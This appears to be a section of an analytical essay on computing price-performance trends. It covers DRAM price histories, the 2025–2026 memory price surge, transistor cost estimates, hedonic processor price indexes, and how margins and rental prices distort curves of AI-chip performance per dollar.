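Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. One H200 server can't hold that much, but it could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. This may be why NVIDIA's gain on Kimi K3 is so much larger. Requiring a minimum speed for each user also increases the measured gain, because an older system can serve very few users as the requirement approaches its top speed. NVIDIA claims that the VR200 has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second for each user, whereas Epoch AI and MLPerf put the difference between the two chips at about a factor of two.

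Benchmarks of this kind also reflect software improvements. According to HardverFokusz.hu, NVIDIA's software improvements alone raised MLPerf results by up to 1.6 times since the previous round. Such gains help users as much as a better chip would, but they aren't progress in hardware.

These tests are closer than peak speed to what someone running AI agents pays for, but they are hard to join to a long series. Del Sozzo and colleagues kept to peak ratings because no benchmark or AI model covers chips from 2007 to 2025. A chart that switched from peak speed to agents per chip after 2024 would rise 41-fold between the H200 and the GB300, while peak 8-bit speed rose 2.3-fold.

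## Memory, transistor and chip prices

A chip's performance per dollar can change while the chip stays the same, because suppliers change their profit margins and shortages come and go. Economists who track the same product can also disagree about how fast its price is falling. Memory has one of the longest price records, and after six decades of falling prices it became several times more expensive in little more than a year.

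### Memory prices and the last year of data

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected memory prices going back to 1957. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of a gigabyte in his data fell 36 percent a year up to 2018, after inflation, halving every 1.5 years. (DRAM, dynamic random-access memory, is the main memory of modern computers.) From 2010 onwards the price fell only 15 percent a year, halving about every four years. A second data set, from the market-research firm Objective Analysis, has a similar slowdown, from 33 percent a year to 12 percent.

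Flamm compiled DRAM prices over shorter periods. His figures up to 1999 come from average world sales prices, and the later ones come from the Bank of Korea's export price index. All are in current dollars. The last column of the table gives the average halving time from 1974 to the end of each period.

| Period | Price change per year | Halving time | Average halving time since 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
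| 1974–1980 | −46% | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 1980–1985 | −43% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1985–1990 | −25% | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | none | 1.8 years |

The long-run average hardly depends on the year the data end, but the apparent curvature depends on it heavily. Data from 1974 to 1995 suggest that progress was slowing, because the halving time tripled, while data from 1985 to 1999 show a strong acceleration at the end. Flamm attributes the slow price decline between 1985 and 1995 to trade disputes that the United States and Europe had with Asian memory makers. Part of the fast decline that followed may therefore have been prices catching up with costs.

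The slowdown of the 2010s has a physical cause. A DRAM cell stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. *The Future of Memory* (2025) explains that newer manufacturing processes still shrink the cells but no longer make them cheaper, because the deep, narrow capacitors are expensive to etch. It describes the cost per byte as flat for over a decade. That is closer to Flamm's last row than to McCallum's 15 percent a year. McCallum recorded the lowest retail price he could find, whereas the Korean index tracks contracts with large buyers.

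Prices then rose steeply because cloud companies bought far more memory for AI and manufacturers moved production towards high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that sit next to an AI chip. The rise had little to do with memory cells themselves. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and forecast a further 90 to 95 percent for the next quarter (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026). Its figures for 2026 were about 80 percent for the second quarter and 40 percent for the third (IT之家, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). In December, it expected another 10 to 15 percent for the fourth (聯合新聞網, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, 2026).

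Multiplied together, these figures give an eightfold rise in five quarters. The average price buyers paid probably rose less, because DRAM revenue rose 3.6-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while the quoted increases for those three quarters compound to nearly fivefold. Many large customers have long-term agreements that cap their prices, and HBM contract prices move less than others. Retail prices rose about threefold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* put a 32-gigabyte kit at about \$392 in August 2026, compared with \$110 to \$140 a year earlier.

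A threefold price rise changes the recent fit much more than the long one. If McCallum's prices had kept falling 15 percent a year until 2025 and then tripled, the average annual decline since 1957 would drop from 36 to about 33 percent. The decline since 2010 would drop from 15 to 8 percent a year, doubling the halving time to about eight years. If prices had instead risen eightfold, as contract prices did, the decline since 2010 would be only 2 percent a year.

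Some charts of McCallum's data would not show the price rise. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) plots, for each year, the lowest price recorded up to that year, so its line can flatten but never rise. This method also picks out moments when memory was unusually cheap, which can be brief. In DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a dated list of prices, a gigabyte cost \$70 in November 2007, \$20 in April 2008 and \$30 in April 2010. The price fell 30 percent a year from November 2007 to April 2010, but rose 22 percent a year if measured from April 2008.

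Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends McCallum's series to 2026 without the record rule. From mid-2024, it uses the listed price, rather than a confirmed sale price, of the cheapest new memory module on Amazon each month. The early decades of the series include magnetic-core memory and other products that came before DRAM. The series therefore spans several technologies, like Kurzweil's, although its latest slowdown occurred within a single technology.

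### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Flamm breaks the cost of a transistor into two parts:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \text{cost of processing a unit of silicon area} \times \text{area per transistor}$$

Each new generation of manufacturing, called a node, traditionally halved the area of a transistor. Equipment became more expensive, but manufacturers kept the cost per unit of area nearly constant by periodically moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips. The cost of a transistor therefore halved with each node. When nodes came every three years, the cost fell 21 percent a year. In the mid-1990s the interval shortened to two years, and the annual decline rose to almost 30 percent.

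The acceleration was real, but Flamm attributes it to coordination across the industry. SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a common roadmap that told suppliers of many technologies when each had to be ready. Such a gain ends once the interval between generations of manufacturing technology stops getting shorter, and in the 2010s that interval lengthened again.

Wafers also stopped getting larger after the industry adopted the current size, 300 millimetres across, around 2002. The 450-millimetre wafers planned for about 2012 never arrived. According to figures Intel published in 2015, its cost per unit of area rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. The area per transistor fell to about 4 percent of its 2002 level, so the cost per transistor still fell by 17 percent a year.

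Other figures from the same years disagree, including an earlier set from Intel itself. Flamm collected them.

| Source | Date | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive | 2012 | Fell about 30% a year from 2001 to 2007, then 18% a year to 2012 |
| Bill Holt, Intel's head of manufacturing | 2015 | Fell 12–18% a year from 2001 to 2012, then 19% a year to 2014 |
| Samsung's director of foundry marketing | 2015 | Rose at the 14-nanometre node and would go on rising |
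| Jones, an industry analyst | 2015 | Rose for nodes below 28 nanometres |
| Flamm, from Intel's forecast and actual shipping date | 2019–2021 | Fell 9.7% a year between Intel's 14- and 10-nanometre nodes |

Intel's cost declines were slowing in its 2012 version of the trend but speeding up in its 2015 version. Flamm thinks the company changed its definition of transistor area in between, from the average on finished processors to a theoretical minimum that leaves out the space needed for wiring. He gets his own figure by keeping Intel's predicted cost for the 10-nanometre node and moving the node's arrival from 2017 to 2019. With Intel's original date, the decline would have been 21 percent a year.

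Intel's figures and the rising estimates also cover different costs. A company that designs a chip pays for the design and for a set of masks, the patterned plates used to project the circuit onto the silicon. Both costs are the same regardless of how many wafers it makes. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under \$30 million in 2004, \$170 million in 2010 and \$270 million in 2014. The cost of a set of masks rose from about \$0.5 million in 2001 to between \$10 million and \$18 million at the 14-nanometre node.

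His figures show roughly who gains from a new node. A wafer cost about \$5,300 to process at 32 nanometres, and the same number of transistors at 14 nanometres cost about \$2,400, on Intel's 2015 numbers. Each older wafer that a company replaces saves about \$2,900. The design costs \$100 million more, so the company has to replace about 35,000 wafers to break even, and more if masks are counted. Intel sold hundreds of millions of processors a year and could easily do so, but the newer node raised the total cost of a product that needed only 5,000 wafers, so both sides could be right about their own chips.

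Volume matters even more for the factories, since *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the cost of a leading-edge plant at \$15 billion to \$20 billion. GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, stopped developing the newest nodes in 2018, which left only Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC pursuing them. *The Future of Memory* reports that the SRAM cells used for processors' on-chip memory can no longer get smaller, so a design with a lot of this memory gains less from a new node than the advertised density suggests.

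*Too cheap to matter* (2026) expects chips made on today's advanced nodes to become extremely cheap in a few years, as older chips did once their factories needed little or no further investment. That seems right for the chips in appliances, but a series of price-performance records tracks the newest chips, which companies buy while the factories are still new. Flamm also sees the revival of old factories as a sign that fewer products are moving to new nodes. No comparable node-by-node estimate seems to have appeared since his, so it is uncertain how fast prices have fallen recently.

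Transistors now account for a small part of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around \$6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes \$2,900 of that cost to HBM, \$1,100 to packaging and less than 15 percent to the logic dies. Even if the chip's 208 billion transistors were free, it would still cost about \$5,500 to make. Epoch AI also estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, before most of the increase in DRAM prices.

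### Why price indexes for the same processors disagree

Byrne and colleagues calculated several price indexes for Intel's desktop processors, and the table compares two of them with the official one.

| Yearly price change, Intel desktop processors | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Adjusted for technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |
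| Adjusted for benchmark speed | −42% | −46% | −42% |

The official index follows individual models, so it barely moved once Intel stopped cutting their list prices. The other two rows are hedonic. Byrne and colleagues took the prices of two neighbouring years and fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}) = a + d\,D + b\,\ln(\text{speed})$$

where $D$ is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient $d$ then gives the price change between the years for a chip of constant speed. This partly answers Nordhaus's objection that hedonic models value a computer's parts instead of the work it does. The version with technical characteristics replaces speed with clock rate, number of cores, memory and similar features. Its results imply that processors hardly improved from 2010 to 2013, although their benchmark scores kept rising.

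The 42 percent is still not the rate at which the price of computing fell. In the regressions for 2009 to 2013, $b$ is about 2.6, so a chip that was 1 percent faster cost about 2.6 percent more. The quality adjustment therefore multiplies each gain in log speed by 2.6. Flamm finds that integer speed grew 17 percent a year in this period, and Byrne and colleagues find that the list prices of new processors fell 11 percent a year. With $b = 2.6$, these rates give a quality-adjusted fall of 41 percent a year. Dividing price by speed instead gives a fall of 24 percent a year. The quality-adjusted price halves every 15 months, and the price per unit of speed every two and a half years.

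The first figure suits a measure of value to buyers, who paid a steep premium for the fastest processors and so gained a lot when a cheaper model offered the same speed a year later. A curve of operations per dollar, such as Kurzweil's, does not include that premium and should use the second figure.

Flamm's own hedonic index fell 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004 but only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. In a market he simulated, a regression that included speed but not the features that affect manufacturing cost found a price decline of \$75, when the true decline was \$10. He also cites a 2017 study in which Sawyer and So added technical characteristics to a regression on benchmark scores. Statistical tests strongly favoured including them, and the estimated price declines for recent years became far smaller.

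Byrne and colleagues use only prices from a model's first year on sale, because they suspect that Intel later gave unlisted discounts. Flamm checked this against the retail prices of 163 processor models and found no change after 2006 in how retail and list prices moved together. But his retail data end in 2010, about when Intel almost stopped changing the list prices of existing models and set out to raise its profit margins. List prices after 2010 are therefore the hardest to interpret, and neither side has the prices that large computer makers paid.

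### One chip at several prices

In August 2026, NVIDIA's customers learned that servers shipped from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15 percent more because of memory costs, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*. The increase covers existing Blackwell systems as well as the new Vera Rubin ones. If a chip's speed stays the same, a 15 percent price increase cuts its performance per dollar by 13 percent.

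The article gives NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, as 75 percent, so \$25 of every \$100 in sales goes on production. If memory is half of that cost and NVIDIA raises a \$100 price to \$115, the implied rise in memory prices depends on whether NVIDIA keeps its margin. If it does, its costs have risen by 15 percent, which would take a 30 percent rise in memory prices. If it passes on only the extra dollars, its costs have risen by \$15, so memory prices have more than doubled and the margin has slipped to 65 percent.

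Rental prices moved much faster. The data company Ornn recorded \$6.11 for an hour on a B200 on 30 May 2026 and \$4.22 on 21 June, according to finanzen.ch's *Schrillen die Alarmglocken bei der NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026). Other providers were charging \$2.12 to \$3.93 in mid-June. The price then rose to between \$5.50 and \$5.80 by early August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and by 28 November EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied price of \$9.52. Older chips became more expensive too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100, which was by then four years old.

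The next table applies these prices to one B200, at 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. To make purchase and rental comparable, it spreads each purchase price over three years of continuous use. The launch price is the range Jensen Huang gave in 2024, although he later said pricing would vary because NVIDIA would not sell just the chip, as Tom's Hardware reported. The selling price is implied by Epoch AI's estimate of an 80 percent margin on the chip.

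| Price used | Dollars per hour | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost, \$6,400 | 0.24 | $37 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Selling price, \$32,000 | 1.22 | $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Launch price, \$30,000–40,000 | 1.14–1.52 | $5.9$ to $7.9 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Selling price plus 15% | 1.40 | $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Rental, 21 June 2026 | 4.22 | $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Rental, 30 May 2026 | 6.11 | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ |
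| Rental, 28 November 2026 | 9.52 | $0.9 \times 10^{18}$ |

The highest and lowest figures differ 39-fold, or about nine years of progress at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips. The rental rows should be lower than the others, since rent also covers the server, electricity, building and owner's profit. Between 30 May and 21 June, falling rents raised performance per dollar by 45 percent, nearly a normal year's gain, but by late November it was less than half its June level.

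Manufacturing cost comes closest to measuring technology, but it has weaknesses too. Epoch AI models several uncertain inputs, such as the share of dies that work, which it puts at 40 to 70 percent. Its estimate leaves out research and software costs. Epoch AI also notes that NVIDIA probably earns less on the complete systems that make up most of its sales than the chip-level margin suggests. The estimate counts memory at the price memory makers charge, so a memory shortage raises it.

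### List prices at the end of a long curve

Changing margins can produce a super-exponential trend by themselves. Suppose the cost of making a given amount of computing power falls 30 percent a year for twelve years. In the first six years, scarcity lets the seller raise its gross margin from 50 to 75 percent, which doubles the price relative to the cost. In the next six, competition brings the margin back to 50 percent. Prices then fall 21 percent a year in the first half and 38 percent in the second. Performance per dollar appears to double every 2.9 years and then every 1.5 years, although the technology improved at the same rate throughout.

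The recent history of AI chips resembles the first half of that example. The newsletter SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85 percent, so its price was more than six times its production cost. A fit that ends with such prices understates technical progress, and if margins fall later, a fit that includes the drop will overstate progress. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned against inferring the pace of semiconductor technology from price or cost movements "even over moderately long periods".

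Defenders of accelerating growth can therefore fairly ask to exclude the margins and shortages of the mid-2020s. But anyone who sets aside 2026 memory prices as the result of a temporary shortage should also set aside the gluts that produced the lowest prices in the record, and the rapid fall in DRAM prices in the late 1990s, which followed a decade of trade disputes.

Even the most generous correction does not bring AI chips back to Kurzweil's curve. At its manufacturing cost, the B200 would do about $8 \times 10^{14}$ dense 8-bit operations per second per \$1,000, and his formula gives a value 140 times higher for 2026.

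The correction can determine the result for slower curves, because a factor of five at the end of a 15-year series changes its average annual growth rate by about 11 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. Launch prices also go out of date quickly. An H100 cost about \$30,000 in 2023 and has had several market prices since, and its rental price rose in 2026, when it would have fallen under any depreciation schedule. A chart that mixes launch prices for some chips with later market prices for others therefore contains bends caused by the choice of date. Fitting the series once with prices paid and once with estimated production costs would show how much of a recent bend comes from the hardware.
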